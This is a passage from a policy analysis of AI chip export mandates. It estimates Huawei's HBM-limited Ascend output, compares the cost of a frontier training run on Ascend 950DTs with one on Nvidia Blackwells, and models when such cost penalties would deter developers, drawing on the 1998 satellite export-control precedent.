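| Epoch AI, median | 2028 | about 1 million H100-equivalents | 1% | Chinese HBM only |
| Epoch AI, heavy smuggling | 2028 | about 11 million | 11% | Ten times as much HBM smuggled as made in China |
| Epoch AI, optimistic | 2030 | 12–18 million | 12–18% of Nvidia's 2028 output | China makes 18 times as much HBM |

The forecast by Patel and colleagues has already proved too low, because Huawei made hundreds of thousands of chips with memory other than HBM. Patel and colleagues had considered this option but judged it unsuitable for leading language models. Forecasts based on HBM can therefore underestimate how far Huawei will adapt, although the extra chips are less useful.

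In Epoch AI's median forecast for 2028, CXMT devotes 100,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of the year. Huawei gets 65% of that HBM, down from 75% in 2026, as rival Chinese chip designers compete for it. XMC makes a tenth as much, all of it for Huawei. These estimates assume that SMIC's wafer supply and the packaging lines keep up, and they would be upper limits if anything other than HBM ran short.

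The forecast of a million H100-equivalents in 2028 counts only chips with Chinese HBM. It leaves out the stockpile, smuggled HBM and chips with slower memory, so it can't be compared directly with the 880,000 for 2026. Counted the same way, Huawei's output is about 120,000 in 2026 and grows about eightfold by 2028.

On that basis, Nvidia's lead would shrink from nearly 200 times in 2026 to about 100 times in 2028. In 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei and 2.7 times as much arithmetic per gigabyte. By 2028, the memory gap falls to 11 times, but the gap in arithmetic per gigabyte grows to 9 times. More HBM would then help Huawei less than it does now, because its chips would have so little arithmetic for each gigabyte.

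Huawei's decision to bring the Ascend 960DT forward to early 2027 does little to change this. The chip should be twice as fast as the 950DT but have three times as much memory as the 96 GB version of the older chip. While HBM is scarce, Huawei could make only a third as many 960DTs as 96 GB 950DTs, so switching would cut the total arithmetic it can ship by about a third. Each chip would also have more memory bandwidth.

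Huawei's slower-memory line could grow. The September roadmap includes a 960PR with a quarter of the 960DT's memory bandwidth, so Huawei seems to be planning a second generation that avoids the scarcest memory. Each 960PR would be worth about one H100 in FP8. A million of them in 2028 would double Epoch AI's forecast, if SMIC and the packaging firms can make that many.

Smuggled HBM could raise Huawei's output, but even ten times as much as China makes itself in 2028 would bring that output to only 11% of Nvidia's. Smuggling that much would cost more than $40 billion at $15 per gigabyte, which Epoch AI calls implausible.

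The 2030 forecast is much rougher. It assumes that China processes 2 million memory wafers a month, compared with the industry estimate of 1.4 million that Epoch AI cites, and uses 30% of them for HBM. It also assumes that Huawei makes only the Ascend 980, at twice the 970's original target speed, or about 8 PFLOPS in FP8. Huawei's September roadmap gives 7.2 PFLOPS, so the forecast should be about 10% lower, at 11 to 16 million H100-equivalents, or 3 to 4.5 million chips.

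SMIC may become the limit by then. China plans to raise advanced production to more than 500,000 wafers a month by 2030, over 15 times the 2025 level, according to the Wall Street Journal. It would have to do so without the most advanced lithography machines, and analysts quoted in 聯合新聞網 think China needs at least ten years to match the machines available now. Huawei's first accelerator with stacked logic, the 990, is also due in 2030. At the defect density in the Kirin example, fewer than 2% of stacks made from two untested 800-square-millimetre dies would work, so Huawei would have to test dies before bonding them, use smaller ones or greatly improve SMIC's yield.

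### How scarcity adds to the cost of a run

A developer that can buy as many chips as it wants pays the market price for a training run and can replace any chips the run takes away from customers. When chips are rationed, the developer can't replace them, so the cost of using a chip for training includes its opportunity cost, which is the value of whatever else the chip could have done.

DeepSeek's published figures show how much profit it can lose by using a chip for training instead of serving customers. A 950DT at September's price, spread over five years, costs about $0.85 an hour, and Chinese electricity adds about $0.10. The same chip brings in about $17.60 an hour at off-peak prices when it serves customers. If customers keep it busy for a quarter of the time and half of the revenue goes on other expenses (both numbers are invented), an hour of training costs DeepSeek about $2.20 in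 lost profit. That is 2.3 times the $0.95 it would record in its accounts. If a rival could buy all the covered chips it wanted at list price, the cost penalty would rise by the same factor, from 1.6 in the earlier invented example to 3.7.

The opportunity cost of using chips for training depends on the size of the run. A small job can use chips at night, when few customers are online, and its opportunity cost may be close to zero. A frontier run occupies tens of thousands of chips around the clock for weeks, including peak hours. The opportunity cost is also higher when the chips come from a service with growing demand than from one with half its capacity idle.

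Nvidia's best chips are also scarce for Chinese developers, who can't buy them freely. Using those chips therefore has an opportunity cost, so the penalty for switching to Ascends rises less or may even fall. A developer in the Gulf or Malaysia would see most of the increase, because it could get covered chips easily but would have to compete with buyers in China for Ascends.

Huawei can't meet demand, and chipmakers are already rationing. Mint's *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites*, which carries the Reuters report on September's prices, says that a smaller firm, Iluvatar CoreX, doubled its shipments to ByteDance this year to 100,000 chips. Some of those were chips it had set aside for its own use.

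The list price is also least reliable for the largest buyers. The quote of 250,000 yuan applies to a customer who wants some of this year's 950DTs and is willing to wait. A developer would need 544,000 of these chips to match 100,000 Blackwell chips, 1.7 times as many as Huawei is likely to make in 2026. Even if Huawei cancelled every other customer's delivery, it would need most of 2027 at the same production rate to fill that order, so nobody could place it at the quoted price.

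## What would one frontier training run cost on each?

A training run the size of the largest one publicly known would cost about $1.4 billion on Ascend 950DTs and about $260 million on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, making the Ascend run 5.6 times as expensive. Reasonable changes to the inputs move that ratio between about 3 and 14. The run would need about 280,000 Ascend 950DTs, most of Huawei's likely 2026 production of that chip. A run ten times larger would need several years' production.

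### The formula

A developer first decides how long the run may take. That decision and the chip's useful speed fix the number of chips:

chips needed = total operations ÷ (run time × peak speed × utilisation)

N = W ÷ (T × P × u)

The cost of the run is then

cost = chips × price per chip × (run time ÷ working life) + electricity + buildings + engineering

C = N × S × (T ÷ L) + E + B + G

Here S is the price of a chip plus its share of the server and network, and L is how long the owner keeps the chip. The developer pays only for the part of the chip's life that the run uses, so the formula assumes the chips have other work before and after.

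Substituting the first formula into the second cancels the run time, and the hardware term becomes W × S ÷ (P × u × L). Doubling the length of a run therefore doesn't change its hardware cost, because the developer needs half as many chips for twice as long.

### A run of 5 × 10^26 operations

The largest publicly known training run is still that of xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it used about 5 × 10^26 operations. Larger runs have probably happened since, because Epoch AI finds that the computing used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, but the leading labs seldom publish their totals.

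A training run of 5 × 10^26 operations needs 6.4 × 10^19 useful operations per second to finish in 90 days (7.8 million seconds). The next table shows how many chips that requires, using FP8 speeds and the midpoint of each utilisation range from the published training runs.

| | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Peak FP8 speed (PFLOPS) | 0.92 | 5 |
| Utilisation | 25% | 30% |
| Useful speed (PFLOPS) | 0.23 | 1.5 |
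| Chips needed | 280,000 | 43,000 |
| Price per chip, with server and network | $71,000 | $84,000 |
| Price of the whole cluster | $19.8 billion | $3.6 billion |

The system prices are the least certain numbers here. The 950DT system price is the $37,255 card price that Reuters reported in September plus $33,600, roughly what China Mobile seems to have paid per chip for servers, network and suppliers' margins beyond the price of the 910C itself. The Blackwell system price is the US list price of a B300 server, $67,000 per chip, plus 26% for the wider network and storage. The 26% comes from SemiAnalysis, which found that a Blackwell rack costing a very large cloud company $3.1 million came to about $3.9 million with networking, storage and other items.

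The last step is to charge the run for 90 days of the hardware's four-year working life, or 6.2% of its price. The earlier electricity comparison used five years, but frontier labs replace their chips sooner. The choice has almost no effect on the ratio. Electricity costs $90 per megawatt-hour on both sides, and buildings cost $10 million per megawatt, spread over 15 years. The Ascend total also includes a hundred extra engineers for a year at $300,000 each (an invented figure).

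| Cost of the run, $ million | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, servers and network | 1,223 | 222 |
| Electricity | 102 | 20 |
| Buildings | 72 | 14 |
| Extra engineers | 30 | – |
| **Total** | **1,427** | **256** |

The Ascend penalty is a factor of 5.6 (1,427 ÷ 256). The Blackwell total is in line with outside estimates. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* puts the costliest training runs in Epoch AI's database at hundreds of millions of dollars, counting hardware and energy as this calculation does. Neither total includes the experiments that come before a final run, which Epoch AI counts separately. A developer who ran those on Ascend would pay the penalty on them too.

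A few months earlier, the same calculation would have been much more favourable to Huawei. With the roadmap speed of 1 PFLOPS, utilisation of 30% for the Ascends and 40% for the Blackwells, and the $20,000 that Epoch AI assumed for a 950DT, the developer would have needed about 214,000 Ascends or 32,000 Blackwells. The Ascends would have cost $4.3 billion and the Blackwells $1.3 billion, or $264 million and $79 million for 90 days of use. The Ascends would therefore have cost 3.3 times as much, rather than 5.6 times, and most of that difference comes from the rise in the 950DT's price.

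Chinese media have published a more optimistic chip count. The Standard's *DeepSeek to use more domestic chips like Huawei for AI training* relays an estimate that training a model with 2 trillion parameters takes 15,000 of Nvidia's B200s or about 30,000 Ascend 950s, only two Ascends per B200. But the B200 is nearly five times as fast as the 950DT in FP8, so matching 15,000 of them would take at least 73,000 Ascends, even with no loss of utilisation. The estimate would make sense if someone had compared the 950's FP4 speed with the H100's FP8 speed, since both are about 2 PFLOPS. It also gives no run length, and a chip count means little without one.

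### Which inputs matter most

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their central values, where the penalty is 5.6.

| Input (central value) | Better for Ascend | Penalty | Worse for Ascend | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend utilisation (25%) | 35% | 4.0 | 15% | 9.2 |
| Blackwell system price ($84,000) | $142,000 | 3.5 | $54,000 | 8.1 |
| Blackwell utilisation (30%) | 20% | 3.7 | 40% | 7.4 |
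| 950DT system price ($71,000) | $54,000 | 4.4 | $85,000 | 6.5 |
| 950DT speed (0.92 PFLOPS) | 1.0 | 5.1 | 0.80 | 6.4 |
| Tuning on the full cluster before the run (none) | – | – | 30 days | 7.4 |
| Electricity ($90 per MWh for both) | $56 for the Ascend run only | 5.4 | $56 for the Blackwell run only | 5.7 |
| Run length (90 days) | 180 days | 5.6 | 45 days | 5.6 |

Utilisation on Ascend affects the result most, and it has the weakest evidence of any input at this scale. The published figures come from runs on about 8,000 NPUs or fewer, and this run would use 280,000 chips. Including the earlier estimate of time lost to network failures in a cluster of about this size raises the penalty to 6.3.

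Software alone can also change utilisation a great deal. Epoch AI cites SemiAnalysis measurements in which the same Nvidia rack generated nearly five times as much text per chip under one serving program as under another. Those measurements are for running a finished model, so they don't transfer directly to training, but they suggest that the 15 to 35% range for Ascend is not especially wide. The Shenzhen team that post-trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro had utilisation across nearly all of that range on one cluster.

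The price of the covered system matters nearly as much, because it varies with the buyer. The $54,000 in the table is the price SemiAnalysis's figures imply for a very large cloud company. The $142,000 is the grey-market price of a B300 server in China, plus $17,000 for the network. A very large cloud company that moved a run to Ascend would therefore face a penalty of about 8, while a Chinese laboratory that had been buying smuggled B300s would face a penalty of 3.5.

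For a Chinese laboratory that rents H200s legally, the penalty is lower still. The run would need about 108,000 H200s. At the five-year contract rate in north-western China, 22.92 yuan ($3.42) per chip per hour, 90 days would cost about $800 million, assuming the rent includes electricity. The Ascend run would cost $1.39 billion with Chinese electricity, 1.7 times as much. A 90-day rental would normally have a higher hourly rate than a five-year contract, which would lower the penalty further. However, few laboratories could find 108,000 H200s to rent in China.

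Training on covered chips will also get cheaper as Nvidia's newer chips spread. Rubin is 3.5 times as fast as Blackwell in FP8. If a Rubin system cost twice as much as a Blackwell one and reached the same utilisation (both assumptions are invented), the penalty would rise from 5.6 to about 10 for a developer who could buy Rubin.

Electricity adds little to the cost, although the Ascend run uses five times as much. Paying extra engineers also adds little, but the time they need can add a lot. An Ascend cluster this size costs about $15 million a day, so 30 days of debugging on the whole cluster would add more than ten times the engineers' pay. A sensible developer would do most of the debugging on a few thousand chips first, as the Shenzhen and China Telecom teams did, but some faults would still appear only at full size.

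A longer run needs fewer chips but costs the same, for the reason given with the formula. A 180-day run would need 140,000 Ascends. According to Epoch AI, longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018.

Training on the 950PR, whose card costs $11,900, could also lower the penalty. The run would need about 320,000 of these cards, and with the same add-on for servers and network, the penalty would be 4.2. The penalty might be lower still, because some of these cards go into plainer servers. The server and network cost about three times as much as the card, so a cheaper card saves less than its price suggests.

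Doing more of the training by reinforcement learning would also reduce the penalty, because that work suits the 950DT better. If memory limited half of the Blackwell run's time, the penalty would fall to about 3.8. A penalty based only on FP8 arithmetic therefore probably overstates the cost for a typical recent model.

### Low, central and high

The low and high cases below change several inputs together.

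| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950DT speed (PFLOPS, FP8) | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Utilisation, Ascend and Blackwell | 30% and 30% | 25% and 30% | 20% and 35% |
| 950DT system price | $54,000 | $71,000 | $85,000 |
| Blackwell system price | $84,000 | $84,000 | $54,000 |
| Ascends needed | 214,000 | 280,000 | 349,000 |
| Blackwells needed | 43,000 | 43,000 | 37,000 |
| Cost on Ascend | $0.88 billion | $1.43 billion | $2.08 billion |
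| Cost on Blackwell | $0.26 billion | $0.26 billion | $0.15 billion |
| **Penalty** | **3.4** | **5.6** | **14** |

In the low case, Huawei sells its cards to a favoured customer for $20,000 each, the chip reaches its roadmap speed and the software is as good as Nvidia's. In the high case, a hyperscaler with a well-tuned Nvidia operation moves to Ascend, pays the price ceiling from China Mobile's latest tender and struggles with the software. All three columns describe a developer who can buy Blackwells at American prices. For that developer, a penalty between 4 and 8 seems much more likely than one outside that range, because the low and high cases each need several inputs to go the same way.

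Scarcity probably adds little to these penalties. The central case already includes $2.31 per hour for each 950DT, counting servers, network, building and power. That is slightly more than the roughly $2.20 in profit DeepSeek would lose in the earlier example. The penalties would rise only if the chips could earn more than $2.31 per hour elsewhere.

### Are there enough chips?

In the central case, the run needs 280,000 Ascend 950DTs at once. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 320,000 in 2026, so a single run would tie up seven-eighths of the year's output for 90 days. The low case would take two-thirds of that output, and the high case would take more than all of it. Nvidia produces the 43,000 Blackwells needed for the same run in less than three days.

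Actual supply may be smaller. TecnoAndroid reports industry estimates that problems packaging Chinese HBM will limit the whole 950 series, including the 950PR, to a few hundred thousand chips this year, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 1.07 million. Large-scale supply of the 950DT is also starting so late that many of the chips in the 2026 estimate may arrive in 2027.

Other customers also have claims on these chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) describes the largest single deployment of the chip that any developer is known to be planning. If DeepSeek used all 160,000 for one run at 25% utilisation, the 5 × 10^26 operations of a run the size of Grok 4's would take 157 days. Such a run therefore looks possible on Ascend in 2027 for the developer that Huawei supplies first, if the whole site stops serving customers for that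 long.

The 950PR is easier to get, though less suited to reinforcement learning. The run would need 43% of the 750,000 units that Epoch AI expects in 2026.

### A run ten times larger

A run ten times the size of Grok 4's would be expected about now if Epoch AI's trend of fivefold growth a year has held. The formula gives a penalty of 5.5 for that run, nearly the same as for Grok 4's, because almost every term grows tenfold.

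| 5 × 10^27 operations in 90 days | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Chips needed | 2.8 million | 430,000 |
| Share of estimated 2026 output | 870% | 7% |
| Price of the cluster | $198 billion | $36 billion |
| Power, with cooling | 5.2 gigawatts | 1.0 gigawatt |
| Cost of the run | $14.0 billion | $2.6 billion |

The Blackwell run would be expensive, but the largest American companies could afford it. Nobody can buy an Ascend cluster that is large enough. The run would need more than five Atlas 950 SuperClusters, the largest cluster in Huawei's 2025 plans. Each would join more than 520,000 Ascend 950DTs in over 10,000 racks, according to Convequity's *Huawei Ascend AI Chip Roadmap & System level performance data*.

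Even spread over a full year, the run would need about 690,000 950DTs, more than twice the 2026 output. If a government gave one developer every Ascend chip of every type that Huawei makes in 2026, the run would take about 195 days at 25% utilisation. By 2028, on Epoch AI's median forecast for chips with Chinese memory, a year's output would finish the run in about four months, again leaving no chips for anyone else.

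Supply is somewhat less tight for work that depends on memory bandwidth. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output, measured by memory bandwidth, to reach 2.8 million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 3.2% of Nvidia's, compared with about 1% when measured by arithmetic. Because reinforcement learning depends more on memory bandwidth, a developer who put much more of a run into it could train a somewhat larger model on Ascends than these chip counts suggest.

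The supply of chips also roughly limits the size of a developer's training run, whatever it is willing to pay. A developer with half of the 950DTs made in 2026, about as many as DeepSeek plans to install, could do about 5.7 × 10^26 operations in a 180-day run. If all the chips were working by spring 2027, the run would finish that autumn, more than two years after the release of Grok 4, whose training run was nearly the same size.

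## How large must the penalty be to deter a capable developer?

A cost penalty of about 5.6x is enough to keep nearly every developer that can legally buy Nvidia chips from switching to Ascends. But Chinese developers mostly can't buy those chips legally, and at the latest grey-market quotes, a run on Ascends would cost them only 1.3 to 1.6 times as much as one on Nvidia chips. To deter a developer that is sure the mandate would stop its run, the penalty has to exceed the value of the finished model divided by the cost of training it on covered chips. For some developers that ratio could be 10 or more.

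### The choice as an inequality

Suppose a model is worth V to its developer and costs C to train on covered chips. The mandate blocks the run with probability q. The developer also puts a price D on what it must disclose and on the control it gives up. If a blocked developer finds out before it has spent the money, training on covered chips is worth on average

(1 − q) × (V − C) − D

On uncovered chips the run costs k times as much, where k is the cost penalty, and it is worth V − kC. The developer does better on uncovered chips when that second amount is larger, which rearranges to

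(k − 1) × C < q × (V − C) + D

The left side is the extra cost of the uncovered run. The right side is the mandate's cost to the developer, which is the profit it expects to lose through denial plus D, the cost of disclosure and lost autonomy. If denial is certain and D is zero, the inequality reduces to k < V ÷ C. A developer whose model is worth ten times its training cost would then accept any penalty below 10.

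The left side should also include the risk of American sanctions for using Huawei's chips, which Blablová and Rahman identify. A developer outside China that has American customers, or wants to keep expanding its Nvidia clusters, could lose far more than the price of one training run.

For most lawful buyers, q is close to zero under the Chip Security Act. A location check shows where a chip is, not what its owner is training, and the draft gives no one the power to stop a training run. The Act poses little risk to a Malaysian company that trains in Malaysia on chips it bought openly, but a large risk to a company holding chips for a barred customer.

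Later rules could be stricter. According to Newsroom America, Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the Act, intends to introduce a bill in the new year that would require a licence to operate advanced GPUs. Officials would verify the licence before a chip could connect. Under such a law, Washington could refuse a licence to a particular developer. Someone who buys chips in 2027 and keeps them for four years has to guess what the rules will be in 2030, and that guess belongs in D even if the present mandate is harmless.

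The guess would have to be very pessimistic to justify Ascends, though. The Blackwell cluster for a run of 5 × 10^26 operations costs about $3.6 billion, and using Ascends adds about $1.2 billion to the cost of the run. On this comparison alone, the owner should switch only if it sees at least a one-in-three chance of losing the entire cluster during the 90-day run. Ascends are no easier to justify over the life of the hardware. The equivalent Ascend cluster costs $19.8 billion, so the owner could lose its Blackwells four times, replace them each time and still spend less, provided that somebody would still sell to it.

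### Runs of $100 million and $1 billion

The table applies the inequality to two run sizes, with D set to zero. The last two columns give the probability of denial above which switching is worthwhile, for a model worth 4 or 10 times its training cost on covered chips. Both multiples are invented. A figure of 100% or more means that switching is never worthwhile.

| Penalty | Extra cost, $100 million run | Extra cost, $1 billion run | Break-even denial, model worth 4× | Break-even denial, model worth 10× |
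|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | $50 million | $500 million | 17% | 6% |
| 3 | $200 million | $2 billion | 67% | 22% |
| 10 | $900 million | $9 billion | 300% | 100% |

If training on chips outside the mandates costs 1.5 times as much as training on governed chips, a modest chance of denial is enough to make a developer switch. At 3 times the cost, the developer must either think denial likely or expect the model to be very valuable. At the central estimate of 5.6 times, switching breaks even at a 51% chance of denial if the model is worth ten times its cost on governed chips, and never pays if the model is worth four times that cost.

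These percentages don't depend on the size of the run because the model's value grows with its cost. But the amount a developer would pay to avoid disclosure may not grow at all. Suppose a developer would pay $100 million to keep records of its chips out of American hands. At a penalty of 1.5, it would move a $100 million run, which costs $50 million extra, but not a $1 billion run, which costs $500 million extra. At a penalty of 3, it would move neither. A dislike of disclosure is therefore more likely to drive away small runs than frontier ones, unless secrecy is worth more for bigger models, which it may well be.

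If compliance adds 1% to the cost of a $100 million run, the mandate costs a developer with no particular secrets $1 million. That developer will stay on covered chips if the same run on other chips would cost more than $101 million, a penalty above 1.01.

### Developers that are already barred

The inequality assumes that the developer can comply, but Chinese developers mostly can't. Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump's chip remarks* reports that Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors on 17 November that the company had stopped shipping even the H200s that Washington had cleared for some Chinese developers. The AI Overwatch Act would write part of this restriction into law by blocking sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, Eastland reported.

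Until November, Chinese companies could rent Nvidia chips in other countries. Since 19 November, data centres abroad have needed a US licence to provide Chinese companies with significant computing capacity on advanced American chips. Singh's *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against serving Chinese firms* reports that companies selling Nvidia chips have gone further, telling neoclouds to drop their Chinese customers if they want more chips. The sellers are now looking for other buyers for GPUs meant for data centres that would have rented to Chinese firms. That should make covered chips a little easier for everybody else to get, and so raise the penalty for developers who are allowed to buy them but train on other chips.

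A barred developer has no compliant option to compare with the uncovered one, so the mandate sets no new price. The mandate's only possible effect is to reduce the illicit supply, by making it riskier for third-country resellers to pass chips on. The developer then either pays a higher grey-market price or gets no chips.

Nvidia servers are already very expensive in mainland China. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters report, says that sellers there were asking more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) for an eight-chip H200 server by the end of October, about three times its price a year earlier. They were asking more than 20 million yuan for a Blackwell server. If the Blackwell server also has eight chips and every other input stays at its central value, these prices change the penalty a great deal.

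| Covered chip the developer gives up | Price per server | Penalty on the Ascend 950DT |
|---|---|---|
| Blackwell, US list price | about $0.5 million | 5.6 |
| H200, grey market, late 2025 | about $0.3 million | 3.4 |
| H200, grey market, October 2026 | $0.9 million | 1.6 |
| Blackwell, grey market, October 2026 | $3 million | 1.3 |

If the price of a Blackwell server rose by about another third, to 27 million yuan, the Ascend run would be cheaper. The H200 figure of 1.6 is probably not far off, since it is close to the 1.7 for a laboratory that rents H200s on a long contract. But these are asking prices, and EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) notes that the H200 price was a quote and doesn't confirm a sale. It also reports that a university bought two H200 cards in October for 437,350 yuan each, about $65,000. That is less than 60% of the quoted price per chip,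 though the quoted price includes a share of the server. Nobody could buy 40,000 smuggled Blackwells at the per-chip price of a single server, either.

A mandate that stopped smuggling would therefore push barred developers onto Ascends. It would still limit them, because they could train only on as many chips as Huawei can make.

### The penalty as a delay

A developer on uncovered chips doesn't have to spend more. It can keep its budget and wait, because researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with fewer operations. If the operations needed fall by a factor of g each year, the wait that cancels out a penalty of k is

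delay in months = 12 × ln(k) ÷ ln(g)

Estimates of g vary a lot. Earlier work by Epoch AI's researchers put it at around 3, while Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put it at about 6. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score. They then used three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained at several sizes with the same recipe, to estimate how much the score rises with computing power alone. They credited any further rise in newer frontier models to better methods.

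The calculation is weakest in the step that uses the Llama models. The two older families imply gains of 4 and 5 times a year, while Llama 3.1 implies 20. Allowing for the uncertainty within each family, the range is 1 to 50 times a year. Following the models with the best methods, instead of those with the highest scores, raises the central estimate to 9 times a year. The calculation also assumes that better methods help equally at every scale, which could not be tested with the data available.

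| Penalty | Delay if g = 3 | Delay if g = 6 | Delay if g = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4 months | 3 months | 2 months |
| 3 | 12 | 7 | 6 |
| 3.4 | 13 | 8 | 7 |
| 5.6 | 19 | 12 | 9 |
| 10 | 25 | 15 | 13 |

Progress would offset a penalty of 3.4, the low case for a developer that can buy Blackwells at American prices, in 13 months at the slower rate and 8 months at the faster rate of sixfold a year. The delay grows with the logarithm of the penalty, so each doubling adds less than five months at the faster rate. If cheaper training on Rubin raised the penalty from 5.6 to 10, the delay would grow by only about four months at that rate.

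Money and delay are alternatives, so adding them together double-counts the penalty. With a penalty of 3.4, the developer of a $100 million run can either pay $240 million more now or train about eight months later at no extra cost. A patient developer will wait, and the left side of the inequality is then the loss from the delay. That loss may be small for a ministry that wants a capable model for its own use, but ruinous for a start-up whose customers leave for whoever has the best model.

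The wait is shorter still for a developer whose budget keeps growing. Ho and colleagues found that the best models' score has risen by about 0.55 a year, from larger runs and better methods together. In their fit, using 3.4 times less computing lowers a model's score by about 0.21. A developer that increased its spending as fast as its rivals, but got 3.4 times less computing for its money, would therefore be only four or five months behind. They also found that the score predicts fairly well the length of task a model can complete, measured by the time a person would need. By that relation, the developer's model could handle tasks about half as long as its rivals' could.

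All of this delays a developer on Ascends but doesn't stop it, because better methods spread. Laboratories publish papers, release models that others can inspect, and lose staff to each other. A developer on Ascends can adopt many of these methods without paying for the research. Its rivals use the same methods on better chips, so it reaches each level of capability some months after they do.

The size of a training run is a poor guide to this lag. An Ascend run as large as Grok 4's, finished in autumn 2027, would benefit from two years of better methods. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, each operation would achieve as much as 36 did in 2025. The developer would end up with a far better model than Grok 4, but it would still trail the models its rivals had trained by then.

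How much the lag matters depends on what the mandate is for. If the aim is to keep American developers ahead, a steady lag is enough while it lasts. But if it is to stop a particular developer from ever building a model that can, for example, run large cyberattacks by itself, the penalty only delays that developer by perhaps a year.

The lag would grow if leading laboratories kept their best methods secret, or if the developer couldn't get enough chips to test new methods at a useful scale. Rationing makes the second quite likely. The formula for the cost of waiting assumes that a developer can always buy the chips it can afford, which isn't true of Ascend buyers.

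### What Chinese laboratories bought

Chinese developers have had some choice between Nvidia and Chinese chips since about 2019, and they have mostly chosen Nvidia. Blablová and Rahman found that more than 90% of the 130 language models they counted from 2017 to 2024 were trained on Western chips. The first model reportedly trained entirely on Chinese hardware, iFLYTEK's Spark 3.5, appeared only in January 2024.

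The Ascend 910B once matched the H100 in 16-bit arithmetic per dollar, but if the cost penalty had been 1, meaning no extra cost, more developers would have used it. Weak software and failures in large clusters probably made the true penalty much higher. DeepSeek reportedly tried to train R2 on Ascends and gave up, so it seems to have reached the same conclusion. Its reported plan to train V5 on them would be evidence against a high penalty.

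Developers' chip choices don't clearly show how large a penalty would deter them, because buyers could not get as many Ascends as they wanted. Huawei reportedly made 200,000 910Bs in 2024, while about a million Nvidia GPUs legally reached China, most of them weakened by Nvidia to comply with US rules. Some developers may have used Nvidia chips only because they were available. When Washington tightened the rules, buyers moved away from Nvidia. According to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the company's share of the Chinese market fell from about 90% before the controls to 50% by May 2025.

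Recent orders suggest that the preference has survived. CNA reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are weak enough to export legally, at a total list price of over $35 billion. That is about $11,700 a card, almost the same as Huawei charges for an Ascend 950PR. The companies ordered four times as many cards as the number of 950PRs Huawei is expected to make this year. Because Huawei has sold out of its chips, the orders don't prove that these companies like Nvidia's card better, but they do show that the companies are not avoiding American chips on principle.

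### Beijing's purchase guidance

The Chinese government has tried to change these choices by discouraging purchases of the H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia designed for China. In July 2026 it slightly relaxed its position on the stronger H200, telling companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy some, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Each company had to apply, stating how many it wanted and why, and the total might be below 200,000. Officials wanted companies to favour Chinese chips for inference. Analysts quoted in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) thought Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" without giving up on self-sufficiency.

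CNA reported, citing anonymous sources, that by mid-November several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s, and that about 600,000 more were stored in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large imports. The stored chips have about as much FP8 computing power as all the Ascends that Huawei will make in 2026. Networked together at 30% utilisation, they could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in 16 days.

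McGuire argued in December 2025 that Chinese companies were so short of computing power that Beijing's refusal of the H20 was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to win access to better chips. The Trump administration approved the H200 the same month, so the tactic seemed to work. But Beijing then held back the H200 too. It may be holding out for Blackwells, though after a year it seems more likely that at least part of the government is willing to go without a lot of computing power so that Huawei keeps its customers.

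The guidance works like a second mandate, imposed by China, because Chinese companies that use covered chips face permit requirements, delay and official displeasure. The government would hardly need to ration permits if these companies preferred Ascends at current prices, so the rationing is consistent with a penalty above 1 even for them. Under the guidance, a Chinese laboratory may train on Ascends even where the inequality, calculated with American rules alone, implies it would stay on Nvidia.

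### The satellite rules of 1998

Opponents of chip mandates often cite what happened after Congress tightened satellite export rules in 1998. American satellite makers had allegedly helped China work out why two of its rockets had failed, so Congress used that year's defence bill to return commercial satellites to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department's rules for exporting weapons. The rules also covered any foreign satellite with an American part. In the early 2000s the French company Alcatel began to market an "ITAR-free" satellite with no American parts, which customers could launch on a Chinese rocket without US approval.

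American satellite companies lost business, by most accounts. A trade association quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Satellite Industry Reeling Under New Export Controls* (2000) said the US share of the world market fell from 75% to 45% in less than two years. Alcatel's share rose from about 10% in 1998 to over 20% in 2004, and The Space Review put American losses since 1999 at between $2.5 billion and $6 billion.

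The US government studied the effect twice, both times using surveys of the industry. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007), led by an Air Force laboratory, reported $2.35 billion in lost foreign sales between 2003 and 2006, which was 17% of the industry's foreign sales but only about 1% of its revenue. The bureau's *U.S. Space Industry "Deep Dive" Assessment* (2014) estimated losses of between $988 million and $2 billion from 2009 to 2012. In it, 257 companies, or 22.5% of those that answered, said the rules had encouraged foreign organisations to design out American parts or avoid buying them.

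*The Myth of "ITAR-Free"* (Hoffner, 2020) argues that people have made too much of the two studies' figures. The studies compared the late 1990s, when the US share was 63%, with 2002 to 2005, when it was 41%, and stopped there. By 2009 the share was returning to its old level, and in 2013 it reached 69%, with the rules still in force. The first ITAR-free satellite flew in 2005, and satellite makers count revenue in the year of launch, usually three years or more after the sale, so the early fall can't have much to do with ITAR-free satellites. The collapse of the dot-com boom and the bankruptcies of American satellite operators such as Iridium are a better explanation.

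By 2013 Thales Alenia Space, which had taken over Alcatel's satellite business, had dropped the whole ITAR-free line. US investigators also found that its most profitable "ITAR-free" satellite had contained American parts, which suppliers such as Aeroflex had provided without applying for licences.

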